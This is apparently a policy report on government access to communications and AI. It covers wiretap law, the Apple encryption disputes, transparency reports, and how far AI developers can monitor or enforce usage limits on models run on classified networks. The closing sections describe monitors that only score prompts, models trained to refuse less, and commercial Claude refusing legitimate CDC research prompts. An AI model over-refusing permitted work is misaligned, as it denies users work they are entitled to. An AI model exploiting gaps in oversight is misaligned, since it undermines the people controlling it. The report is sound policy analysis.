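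Testimony to the Church Committee suggested that the telegraph companies had understood from the start that the NSA would take only the messages of foreign intelligence targets. But RCA Global and ITT World Communications handed over most of their international traffic and let the NSA select messages from it. From the early 1960s, the agency also picked out the messages of Americans on its watch lists, including opponents of the Vietnam War. Western Union International kept more control by sorting the traffic itself and supplying copies of messages for certain foreign targets, plus everything sent to one country.

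The companies had also decided to keep no documents. By 1975, the government's only papers about the arrangement concerned discussions in 1947 and 1949, when executives sought fresh assurances. Defense Secretary James Forrestal had promised them protection for as long as the Truman administration lasted, but the programme continued for 22 years after Truman left office.

Congress responded to such abuses with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which generally required a court order for this kind of spying inside the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass that requirement. The agency intercepted calls and emails between the United States and other countries without warrants when it suspected a link to al-Qaeda, and it collected phone and internet records in bulk.

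AT&T was among the companies that helped. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed in 2006 that equipment in a San Francisco building split the light in fibre-optic cables, sending a copy of the internet traffic to a locked room. The government gave the companies that took part letters stating that the president had authorised the programme and, in most cases, that the attorney general had found it lawful. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that one letter, covering less than 60 days in 2004, attributed the legal finding to the White House counsel instead. Justice Department lawyers had refused to confirm that part of the programme was lawful.

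Qwest, a phone company in the western United States, reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said through his lawyer that he had asked whether the NSA had a warrant or other legal process, learned that it did not, and concluded that the request broke telecommunications law. While defending himself against insider-trading charges, Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had retaliated by withholding contracts. No court upheld the claim, and a jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007.

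Customers filed about 40 lawsuits over the programme, mostly against the phone companies. In 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity. Courts had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had not helped, or that it had acted on written assurances that the programme was authorised and lawful. A federal judge dismissed the cases the following year.

Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency, and that punishing them would make others hesitate to help in the next one. This argument is reasonable as a matter of fairness, since the companies could not check a classified legal opinion. But the dismissals meant that no court ruled on whether the companies had broken the law. AT&T ended up no worse off for helping than Qwest did for refusing, although AT&T could not have counted on that in 2001.

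The same statute replaced informal help with compulsory orders supervised by the secret surveillance court. A company could object to an order there, as Yahoo had already done under an earlier law.

SHAMROCK mainly shows that a shared understanding about purpose does little to limit an agency once it selects the material itself. That lesson applies closely to AI, because a developer whose model runs on a classified network is in much the same position as RCA. AI developers are better off in that they have written contracts, but the Pentagon's assurance to OpenAI about the NSA may last no longer than Forrestal's did unless it is in the signed contract.

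The lesson about lawsuits applies less well to AI developers. AT&T's customers could sue because AT&T owed them legal duties of privacy. Someone an agency tracks with an AI model may never have dealt with the developer and would struggle to sue it. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by helping than AT&T did, and courts are less likely to hear about the surveillance.

Qwest's refusal gave its customers some protection because the NSA could not get their full records from anyone else. An AI developer's refusal, by contrast, protects people only if the agency cannot buy a comparable model elsewhere.

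### What CALEA requires

By the early 1990s, digital switches and services such as call forwarding were making wiretaps harder to carry out, even when police had a court order. The FBI asked Congress to preserve its existing access. Congress responded by passing the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires phone companies to design their networks so that they can carry out wiretaps.

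CALEA requires a carrier to be able to isolate one customer's calls, along with data such as the numbers dialled, and deliver both to the police at another location. The carrier must do this without alerting the customer or exposing anyone else's calls. CALEA does not authorise any surveillance, so the police still need a court order or other legal authority. One of the carrier's employees must also take part in activating a tap at its switches, so the police cannot do it alone.

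CALEA does not cover "information services" such as email and websites, or require carriers to decrypt messages unless they provided the encryption and hold the key. The government cannot use the law to dictate a particular design or forbid a new feature. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, extended the law to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

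Congress authorised $500 million to refit equipment installed before 1995. Carriers generally pay to make newer equipment comply, but if the FCC finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable, the government can pay the extra cost or go without the capability.

CALEA was a compromise, and parts of it would suit AI developers well. Under the law, the company takes part in each tap, and the government cannot veto new products. A chatbot is probably an information service and so exempt from CALEA's design rules, but the government can still use a valid warrant to obtain conversations the developer has stored.

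How CALEA divides costs is less relevant to AI. Carriers pass most of the cost on to their customers, so the police have little financial reason to limit their requests. An agency normally has to pay for a specially trained model, unless the government compels the developer to supply one on other terms, as it might try to do under the Defense Production Act.

### When intruders use the wiretap system

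The clearest case of built-in access being used against its owner comes from Greece. In March 2005, the Greek prime minister learned that someone was tapping his mobile phone. The other targets included the mayor of Athens, an employee of the US embassy and at least 100 more dignitaries. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) traced the taps to rogue software in the exchanges of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator.

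Ericsson, which made the exchanges, had included basic functions for lawful interception. To use them, an operator had to buy more hardware, software and passwords, which Vodafone had not done, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006). The intruders activated the functions themselves and had the exchanges copy calls to prepaid phones they controlled. Without the management software, Vodafone also lacked the usual record of active taps, which might have exposed the intruders' taps.

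The rogue program had 6,500 lines of code, and Vodafone discovered it only after asking Ericsson to investigate problems with text messages (The Register, 2007). Vodafone then removed the program instead of watching what it did, and erased log data that investigators needed. Greek regulators fined the company €76 million. According to *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis), the computer security researcher Matt Blaze took the case as evidence that interception features attract abuse, and Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, agreed but put more emphasis on good logs and procedures.

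The Salt Typhoon intrusions, which US officials discovered in 2024 and attribute to China, were much larger. The hackers breached at least nine American telecoms companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. According to FBI figures reported by Fortune (2025), they intercepted more than a million call records and targeted the calls and texts of over 100 Americans, including Donald Trump. The wider campaign, which began in 2019, affected organisations in more than 80 countries.

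The evidence that CALEA systems let the hackers in is weaker than many accounts suggest. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) says only that public reporting "suggests" the hackers may have targeted the access systems. But the privacy group EPIC asserts that the hackers got in by exploiting the system that CALEA required.

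The hackers copied information about wiretaps, but that does not prove they entered through the wiretap system, and the networks had many other weaknesses. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that a 2022 report commissioned by CISA had warned of "major structural vulnerabilities". CISA kept that report from the public for four years. The hackers might well have got in without CALEA, but its systems probably gave them something more valuable to take. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a list of active taps which of its agents the FBI was watching.

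In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA also requires carriers to secure their networks, a reading that EPIC (2025) supported. The commission withdrew the ruling that November. Having the government run the access systems would not remove the risk of intrusion either. Early in 2026, intruders breached a network that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps, as Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reported.

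The same danger applies directly to stored conversations with AI. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their crimes, and a tool that lets a developer's staff retrieve any user's history for the police would be just as useful to a spy.

If a developer gives a security agency a separate version of Claude, trained to refuse fewer requests, the risk is that someone steals that version. Training it does not create a vulnerability in the version everyone else uses. But the developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model, whereas a carrier can close an access system that has been breached.

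This lesson can also count against the developers. Some limits on military use would be easier to enforce if the developer could monitor its model on a classified network or shut it down remotely. The Pentagon could fairly object that any such connection would give foreign spies another way in.

### Law enforcement's case

Police and intelligence agencies argue that these risks are worth taking because intercepted messages solve serious crimes, and there is evidence that interception does solve them. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it picked up a message from Najibullah Zazi, who was in the United States and wanted advice on making explosives. The NSA told the FBI, which found that Zazi and two accomplices planned to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had been using the compulsory system that Congress set up in 2008, which the federal privacy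 oversight board later credited with exposing the plot.

In 2020, French and Dutch police hacked EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug gangs, and read messages as users sent them. By 2023, the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests worldwide, according to Europol, the EU's police agency. This is good evidence that messages are valuable to investigators, and that investigators can sometimes get them without built-in police access, which EncroChat didn't have. Hacking is less promising for ordinary phones and apps, because a flaw that the police keep secret leaves millions of innocent users exposed.

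There is less evidence that the warrantless programme after 2001 produced results. Inspectors general from five agencies reported in 2009 that most of the leads it sent to the FBI had no connection to terrorism, though some had value. This comparison weakens the claim that agencies must avoid the courts to get results, but it doesn't show that court supervision makes surveillance more effective, because the programmes collected different things.

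The British government defends access to encrypted data on principle. A judge can authorise the police to search a suspect's home, car or post, and a spokesperson said that "the online world is no different" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The analogy is fair when a company already holds a key, but weaker when the state wants the company to keep a key to every customer's data in case the police later suspect one of them.

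### Clipper and the locked iPhone

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between two federal agencies. Before each call, the chip sent a block of data identifying itself, so that police with legal authority could ask both agencies for their halves of the key.

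The design was voluntary, and most manufacturers ignored it because they saw little demand, especially abroad, for a product whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, found a way to keep the encryption but defeat the government's access. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the identifying block, so a user could try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted a false one. That takes about 65,000 attempts, or 42 minutes on the hardware he tested. The government abandoned Clipper within a few years.

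The administration never forced a company to use Clipper, so Clipper's failure is mainly evidence about voluntary standards. The FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple was about compulsion. A couple had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI had recovered an iPhone that one of the killers used for work. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this feature and let the FBI guess passcodes quickly.

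The FBI had a strong case on the facts. It had a warrant, the killer was dead, and his employer, which owned the phone, had agreed to the search. Apple replied that the software would work on other iPhones and that other prosecutors would soon ask for it. The worry was realistic because the government was already seeking Apple's help with a phone in a New York drug case, where another judge ruled for Apple.

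The courts never settled the matter because the FBI dropped the case in March 2016, announcing that an outside firm had opened the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that one FBI unit only began asking outside firms for help just before the government went to court, and that one of those firms was already about 90 percent of the way to a solution.

Refusal can still hamper investigators. After a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a Florida naval base in December 2019, the FBI took more than four months to get into his iPhones without Apple's help. The phones contained evidence of years of planning and contact with al-Qaeda, which would have been much more useful in the first week.

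### Apple and the British notice

Apple's current dispute concerns iCloud, its online storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to customers' backups and can open them when it receives a valid legal demand. An optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys for most data only on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot hand over that data in readable form.

In January 2025, the British government reportedly gave Apple a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice requires a company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, but doesn't itself authorise surveillance. This requirement can include removing encryption that the company applied. The company can't reveal the notice's existence without the government's permission.

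Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes court documents indicating that the order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world. The documents relied on assumed facts, which let the parties argue the law without confirming what happened, so the order's real scope remains uncertain.

In February 2025, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British customers rather than build a way around the encryption. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, treats this as a refusal to create a back door, while Martin says Apple effectively complied. Both are partly right, because Apple kept its promise never to build a back door, but British police can now use warrants to get backups that the feature would have put out of reach.

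The United States objected to the demand, and in August 2025 its director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order limited to British users. The tribunal that hears such cases dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

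On 19 November 2026, the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's argument that confirming the Apple notice would damage national security. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that the judges inferred officials had authorised some of the press briefings about the notice, so confirming it would tell hostile states little new. Keenan and Basri say this was the first time a British court had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

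The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the government's powers may not extend to regulating the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. The government's spokesperson answered that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". New British users still cannot turn the feature on. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple has not set a deadline.

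### Would refusal work the same way for AI?

In the San Bernardino case, Apple had a strong position because iPhones accept only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. The FBI could not hire a rival to write the same update, so it had to find a flaw in the phone. Anthropic had a similar advantage on the military's classified systems, but only until the Pentagon signed up other suppliers. A developer's refusal can delay a use of AI and make it more expensive, but it will rarely prevent that use for long unless other developers refuse too.

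AI developers would also struggle to copy Apple's solution in Britain. A cloud backup service can store data it cannot read, but a chatbot has to process a readable prompt to answer it. A developer can still delete conversations quickly so it has less to hand over when ordered to. But a government that objected could require the developer to keep conversations, much as Britain wants Apple to keep its encryption keys.

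Withdrawal is simpler and fairer to bystanders when the dispute is over an agency's own use of a model. When Apple removed its encryption feature, British customers who had nothing to do with the dispute lost protection. A developer that declines a military contract doesn't have to take anything away from its other users, although Anthropic's experience suggests that the government may try to drive some of them away.

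The British spokesperson said that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Hegseth made much the same complaint about Anthropic's veto over military operations. But in Britain, the police normally need a warrant, which a senior judge has to approve, to read a suspect's backup. An any-lawful-use contract has no equivalent step. Some uses of the model will need a warrant under other laws, but for many, including the analysis of purchased data about Americans, the agency may be the only one to decide whether the use is lawful.

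## What can transparency reports reveal about security demands?

A transparency report is a periodic report in which a company counts government demands for user data and its responses to them. Google was the first internet company to publish one, in April 2010. It received 5,950 requests from US authorities in the first half of 2011, mostly about criminal matters, according to eWeek's *Google Gets Nearly 6,000 Data Requests From Uncle Sam*. Google could not include orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), because the law barred companies from disclosing them.

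### Yahoo's secret refusal

In 2007 Congress let the government demand foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each target. Yahoo refused to comply, and the secret surveillance court ruled against it in April 2008. Yahoo could not tell the public about the case at the time.

Yahoo's lawyers wrote in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that they could read the ruling four days after the court issued it, but could not take notes. When Yahoo appealed instead of complying, the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The total would have passed $25 million in the first month and $400 million in the second.

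Yahoo complied, and then lost the appeal without seeing much of the government's evidence. It did establish, over the government's objection, that a company may challenge an order by relying on its users' constitutional rights. The government also showed papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Yahoo, however, could not discuss the case with those companies or its users for years. The appeals court published its opinion in January 2009 with Yahoo's name removed, and the press identified the company in June 2013. Details such as the threatened fines came out only in September 2014, when about 1,500 pages of legal documents became public (Feeney, 2014).

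### From Snowden to the reporting bands

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting data from Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and others. The companies wanted to publish how many users this affected. At first the government allowed only totals that combined criminal and security demands. Microsoft reported 6,000 to 7,000 demands for the second half of 2012, according to SecurityWeek, but readers could not tell how many were security demands.

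Google and Microsoft asked the surveillance court for permission to publish more. In a settlement in January 2014, the government agreed to let companies report security demands separately, in bands of 1,000. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 wrote a similar system into law and added narrower bands. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a company choose among these formats:

| How often | Width of band | What the company reports | Delay |
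|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 500 or 1,000 | FISA orders for content, FISA orders for other data, and national security letters, each separately | At least 180 days for FISA orders |
| Twice a year | 250 | One combined total | None |
| Once a year | 100 | One combined total | At least a year |

National security letters are FBI demands for basic subscriber details, such as a name and address, and do not need a judge's approval. In each reporting format, a company can also report the number of accounts targeted, in bands of the same width.

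A further delay applies to new products. If a company that uses the 500 or 1,000 bands receives its first order for a new service, it must leave that order out of its reports for 540 days. Google and Microsoft both use bands of 500, so a first order for conversations with one of their chatbots might not appear for a year and a half. The extra delay does not apply if the chatbot is an enhancement of an existing product.

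### Reading a band

For July to December 2024, Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* gives 0–499 FISA orders seeking content and 26,000–26,499 affected accounts. The first band reveals almost nothing by itself. As Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) points out, companies that received 0, 20 or 498 demands must all report the same band.

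Together, the two bands show that Microsoft received at least one order, because orders affected at least 26,000 accounts. Even if there were 499 orders, each would have affected more than 50 accounts on average. The real average may be much higher, because under Section 702, the part of FISA that covers foreigners abroad, the court approves the programme once a year rather than approving each target.

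The account figures also show an increase over time. Microsoft's *US National Security Orders Report* gives 11,000–11,999 accounts for the second half of 2011, less than half the number for late 2024. Google reported 2,000–2,499 accounts under content requests in early 2009 and 118,000–118,499 in late 2023, while its band for the number of requests fell from 500–999 to 0–499. Request counts alone would therefore have given the impression that surveillance was shrinking.

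A band of 500 is quite precise for a company with 26,000 affected accounts but nearly useless for one with 30. Even the large figures leave out which agency asked, what it suspected, how many of the users were American, and which product held the data. They also count accounts rather than people, and one person may have several accounts.

Nobody outside the company and the government can check the figures in a transparency report. Microsoft mistakenly reported 1,000–1,499 FISA content orders for the first half of 2016, and BetaNews' *Microsoft transparency report reveals first National Security Letter* reported that the company's FISA orders had doubled. Microsoft then corrected the range to 0–499.

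### Gag orders and canaries

Twitter tried to publish the exact numbers of security demands it received from July to December 2013. The FBI classified the numbers, and Twitter sued in 2014. In March 2023 a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny, its most demanding test for limits on speech, and still ruled for the government after reading classified evidence, according to vLex's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*.

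Tillman and Strohm (2023) reported in *Twitter must keep details about U.S. government's data requests secret* that the government worried the details could tip off foreign adversaries. If Twitter's count of requests rose from two to forty, a spy service that had recently moved its agents to the platform might conclude that the FBI had noticed. That is a good reason to withhold small, recent numbers, but it is less convincing for figures that were nine years old when the court ruled. EFF called the decision a new low in judicial deference to classification.

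Gag orders stop companies from telling the affected users about a demand. The FBI can attach one to a national security letter, but it must periodically review whether secrecy is still necessary. When it lifts a gag, the company can publish the letter and raise the lower end of the range it reports. After one such release, Google changed its range for late 2015 from 0–499 letters to 1–499, and the range for that period is now 12–499. According to Microsoft, current law never allows recipients of FISA orders to disclose them.

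Courts also issue secrecy orders in ordinary criminal cases. Microsoft sued the Justice Department over these orders in April 2016, after receiving 2,576 in 18 months, about two-thirds of which had no end date. The department responded in October 2017 by telling prosecutors to justify each order individually and usually to limit it to a year. Microsoft dropped the suit, so the court never decided whether indefinite secrecy orders are constitutional.

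The new policy does not seem to have made secrecy rare. In 2021 Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, told Congress that the company had been receiving 2,400 to 3,500 secret demands a year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it receives thousands of secret data requests each year*. He called court-ordered secrecy "routine" and wanted the government to notify targets once an order expired (Fortune, 2021).

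Some companies have tried to get around gags with a warrant canary, a published statement that they have never received a certain kind of secret order. A company that receives such an order then removes the statement. Apple's first transparency report, in 2013, included a canary about one type of order for business records, but later reports omitted it. The discussion site Reddit removed a broader canary in 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment.

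The public can learn from a canary only that something may have changed. Apple might have received an order, or its lawyers might have become cautious. It is also unclear whether a court could order a company to keep publishing a canary that had become false.

### What AI developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted the cloud companies' format. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and its *Trust & transparency* page, and from Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*. Content means prompts, files and the model's answers, while non-content means data such as names and payment details. The numbers in brackets show how many requests the developer handed over data for.

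| Period | Developer | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | OpenAI | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| January–June 2025 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July–December 2025 | OpenAI | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | Anthropic | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |
| January–June 2026 | OpenAI | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI grew about elevenfold in 18 months. The numbers are still small compared with the 28,120 law enforcement requests Microsoft received in the second half of 2024, but investigators are learning to ask for chatbot conversations. Anthropic also received seven requests in late 2025 to preserve data while an agency obtained the legal papers to demand it. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, last updated in July 2026, lists no later report on government requests.

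These counts miss some conversations with the developers' models. Anthropic encourages agencies to seek a business customer's data from the customer. When someone uses Claude through a cloud provider that doesn't share the content with Anthropic, agencies would also have to seek that content from someone other than Anthropic.

For national security demands, OpenAI chose bands of 250 and reported 0–249 demands and 0–249 accounts for late 2025. Unlike Microsoft's figures, these are consistent with no demands at all, but they do rule out demands covering thousands of OpenAI accounts in that period. Anthropic chose the narrower yearly band and reported 0–99 demands and 0–99 accounts for 2024. This format requires a longer delay, so Anthropic cannot use it to report on 2026, the year of its dispute with the Pentagon, until the end of 2027.

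### Referrals that nobody requested

Developers also report conversations to the police on their own initiative, and counts of government requests don't include these reports. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic reported that she had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

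In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) examined what companies tell users about such referrals. They drew up eight criteria for a justified referral, based partly on the rules for when a therapist or an email provider may break confidentiality. For example, a referral must involve serious danger to life or physical safety and follow human review. The danger should normally be imminent and have an identifiable target. Three of the researchers then judged 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI against the criteria that apply to companies. All three agreed on 41 of 48 judgements, and they settled the rest by majority.

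No company disclosed the specific facts that lead to a referral, required an identifiable target, or promised to tell the user afterwards. OpenAI came closest to meeting these criteria. Its safety notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks of harm to others, and describes review by trained staff. But its privacy policy also allows sharing with governments to protect property and rights, and OpenAI does not explain which document prevails. Anthropic's terms cover serious harm to people or property and leave the decision to the company's "sole discretion".

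The study covers only published policies, so companies may be more careful in practice. Its criteria also rest on the researchers' view that AI conversations should be private by default. Someone who gives more weight to preventing attacks might accept a vaguer threshold for referrals, since the Tumbler Ridge killer had not, by OpenAI's account, revealed a credible and imminent plan. But that would not justify keeping the number of referrals secret, and developers could easily add that number to their existing reports.

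### What the counts leave out

The larger gap is that transparency reports leave out what agencies demand as customers. Anthropic reported 22 demands for user data for the second half of 2025. During those months, the Pentagon also told the company to remove all its usage restrictions, and they began negotiating over the last two restrictions. A count of data requests doesn't include such demands, so someone who relied on Anthropic's report would have thought the government wanted very little from the company.

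The counts also leave out other recent demands. teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI delayed the model's full public launch in June 2026 at the government's request. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* reports that Anthropic cut access to some of its most powerful models the same month because of a Commerce Department order. The public heard about both because they affected ordinary customers, who would not notice an agreement to loosen a safeguard on a classified network.

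Adding these demands to the existing totals would not help much. Requests for one person's messages are roughly comparable to each other, but a single exception to a usage policy might permit millions of uses. Readers need a description of what a developer has allowed more than a count of the demands it has accepted.

### A register of exceptions

Developers could publish a register that describes each exception in general terms. Two of Anthropic's arrangements show what the entries might contain. Their details are public but scattered across company announcements and a court ruling.

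| Entry | 2024 exception | Pentagon terms, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of customer | Selected US government agencies | US military |
| Uses permitted | Foreign intelligence analysis | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection |
| Uses still forbidden | Include weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations | Include lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
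| Changes to the model or safeguards | None announced | Model trained to refuse less; monitor cannot block prompts |
| Start date | June 2024 | Not public |

Each entry should also give a review date and, where the law allows, state whether the developer agreed voluntarily or under a legal order. A separate count could cover requests for looser terms or altered safeguards, including any the developer refused. The register would leave out the names of agencies and targets, the networks involved, and technical details that might help someone defeat a safeguard.

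Some companies have set partial precedents. Snowflake, a cloud data company, states in its *Law Enforcement Requests Transparency Report* (2026) that it has built no back doors for any government, which is a disclosure about the product rather than user data. OpenAI's national security principles, published in July 2026, say that the company should be transparent about how its technology "can and cannot be used" (*Our approach to government and national security partnerships*). Those principles set out what OpenAI may approve, whereas a register would record what it has approved.

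A serious objection from the government is that even general entries could help an enemy. A new permission for offensive hacking might suggest that an operation is coming. Foreign spies who read an entry about a model with fewer refusals would learn that there is such a model to steal. Each entry would also reveal more than a single data request among thousands does, because there are only a few developers and perhaps a few dozen exceptions.

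Delaying publication would solve much of the timing problem. The reporting law already delays disclosures about FISA orders by six months to a year, and a register could do the same. The risk of theft is a weaker reason for secrecy when developers advertise their government models, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

Congress has also required similar disclosure for secret law. The statute published by govinfo requires the director of national intelligence to review the surveillance court's significant rulings for release. If the director withholds a ruling entirely, the public must still get an unclassified summary of how the court interpreted the law. An exception to a developer's usage policy is more like one of these rulings than a wiretap order, because it describes what an agency may do in general without identifying whom it is watching.

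Some exceptions would reveal too much even in a delayed summary, such as one involving a capability that no adversary suspected. The developer could leave those out, state that the register is incomplete, and give the full text to the congressional intelligence committees. The developer would need the agency's consent to publish anything classified, so it should settle the wording of an entry before signing the contract, while it can still decline.

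## Can a developer see or enforce limits once an agency runs its model?

How much a developer can see or control depends mainly on who operates the computers that run its model. Anthropic handed Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a prime contractor and had little role in running it afterwards. OpenAI says it operates its Pentagon service itself. The table compares the two arrangements, using an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California for Claude Gov and OpenAI's description of its agreement for the other. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence about Claude Gov, but outsiders have not been able to check OpenAI's description.

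| Means of enforcement | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Fewer than in the commercial model | Safety-trained models only |
| Classifiers | A monitor scores prompts for risk but cannot block them | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| Logs | Anthropic cannot see prompts or risk scores | OpenAI has not said which logs it can read |
| Staff | Anthropic supplies the model and responds to feedback | Cleared engineers and safety researchers |
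| Audit rights | None known | None published |
| Updates | Anthropic trains a new model; the Pentagon tests it and decides when to deploy it | OpenAI updates the classifiers; who approves new models is not public |
| Shutting the model down | Anthropic cannot | OpenAI says only that it could end the contract |

### Refusals built into the model

A refusal trained into a model works even on a network with no connection to the developer. Removing it normally takes retraining, which the agency cannot easily do. Refusals catch requests that are objectionable on their face. For example, Biddle reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes. But refusals miss problems that depend on facts outside the conversation. A model asked to summarise intercepted messages usually cannot determine whether a judge approved the interception, or whether an officer will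 check the summary before acting on it.

The customer also has some influence over what a model refuses. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model with prompts that resemble real tasks, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. A model that refused too much would probably fail them, so a model that reaches a classified network is likely to refuse only in cases the Pentagon finds acceptable.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude may not apply to its military models. The document, released in January 2026, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and told TIME magazine that it would not necessarily train its military models on the same text. He concludes, as the District Court did, that the real limits on military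 use were contractual.

Outsiders know little about refusals in OpenAI's military models either. OpenAI says it rejected the "minimal refusal rates" wording, which was part of a definition of "OpenAI Mission Models". The February amendment still has a heading for testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted everything under it, so outsiders cannot tell how they differ from the models OpenAI sells to everyone else.

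### When a model refuses legitimate work

Refusals can also stop work that nobody objects to, as happened in 2025 when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Judge Lin's order does not describe the prompts, but disease researchers have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a safeguard against biological weapons could easily misclassify their questions as an attacker's.

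Anthropic fixed the problem, though an email from its negotiations with the Pentagon still described it as "almost resolved". Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the fix.

The incident partly supports the Pentagon's fear that a model might refuse a request in a crisis. A unit under missile attack can't wait for a supplier to sort out a refusal the way a health agency can. The obvious precaution, which the Pentagon already takes, is to test the model on the agency's own work before relying on it.

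The CDC's problem surfaced quickly because people notice when a model refuses. Users have no reason to complain when a model complies with a request that breaks the contract, so a developer that relies on customer feedback will hear far more about excessive refusals than about breaches.

### Classifiers and logs

An operator can update a classifier without retraining the model, so adapting it to a new kind of misuse is much faster than adapting trained refusals. Like refusals, though, a classifier works only on text. Whoever runs the servers decides whether it blocks prompts, only records them or runs at all. The risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor might still help a Pentagon inspector who reads them.

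Logs can reveal patterns that no single prompt would. One query about a phone's location might be routine, but ten thousand about people in the same American city would look like mass surveillance. On a classified network, however, the logs are classified too, and the agency decides who reads them. The Intercept reported that Amodei did not know, when Bloomberg News asked him, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

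Wei and Shu (2026), who defend state control, argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that the armed forces should own the refusal rules, the logs and the choice of model version, and should treat each supplier's model as a replaceable part. Otherwise, they argue, a supplier with no command authority can shape what an army is able to do by changing a filter or threatening to withdraw.

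Wei and Shu's proposed log would record the model version, the prompts, any rules triggered, what people decided and what happened next. They have not tested the design, but it would produce a better record than a developer could keep, because a developer does not see what officers do with the model's answers. However, the agency would be checking itself unless an inspector general or a congressional committee could also read the log.

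### Staff and audits

People who work alongside an agency's staff can learn things that never appear in a log, such as the reason for a request. OpenAI's engineers can work inside combatant commands, and the 2025 contracts let all four developers receive briefings on military missions. But a few engineers can watch only a small part of a department of three million people, and the Pentagon chooses what goes into the briefings. It also grants the engineers' security clearances and can withdraw them.

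An engineer with a security clearance who saw an agency break the developer's terms could not describe classified details to the press, or even to a manager without clearance. The engineer could go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but these channels are mainly for reports of illegality, waste and abuse. It is unclear how they would treat a lawful use that only violated the developer's terms.

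An audit right would let the developer, or an auditor acting for it, inspect the logs. This could catch a breach nobody had reported, as long as the auditor could choose which records to see. Neither OpenAI's published extracts nor Google's leaked terms mention such a right, though there may be one in the "System Oversight" section that the government redacted from OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says the Pentagon also plans a working group with developers and cloud providers, but describes it only as a forum for discussion.

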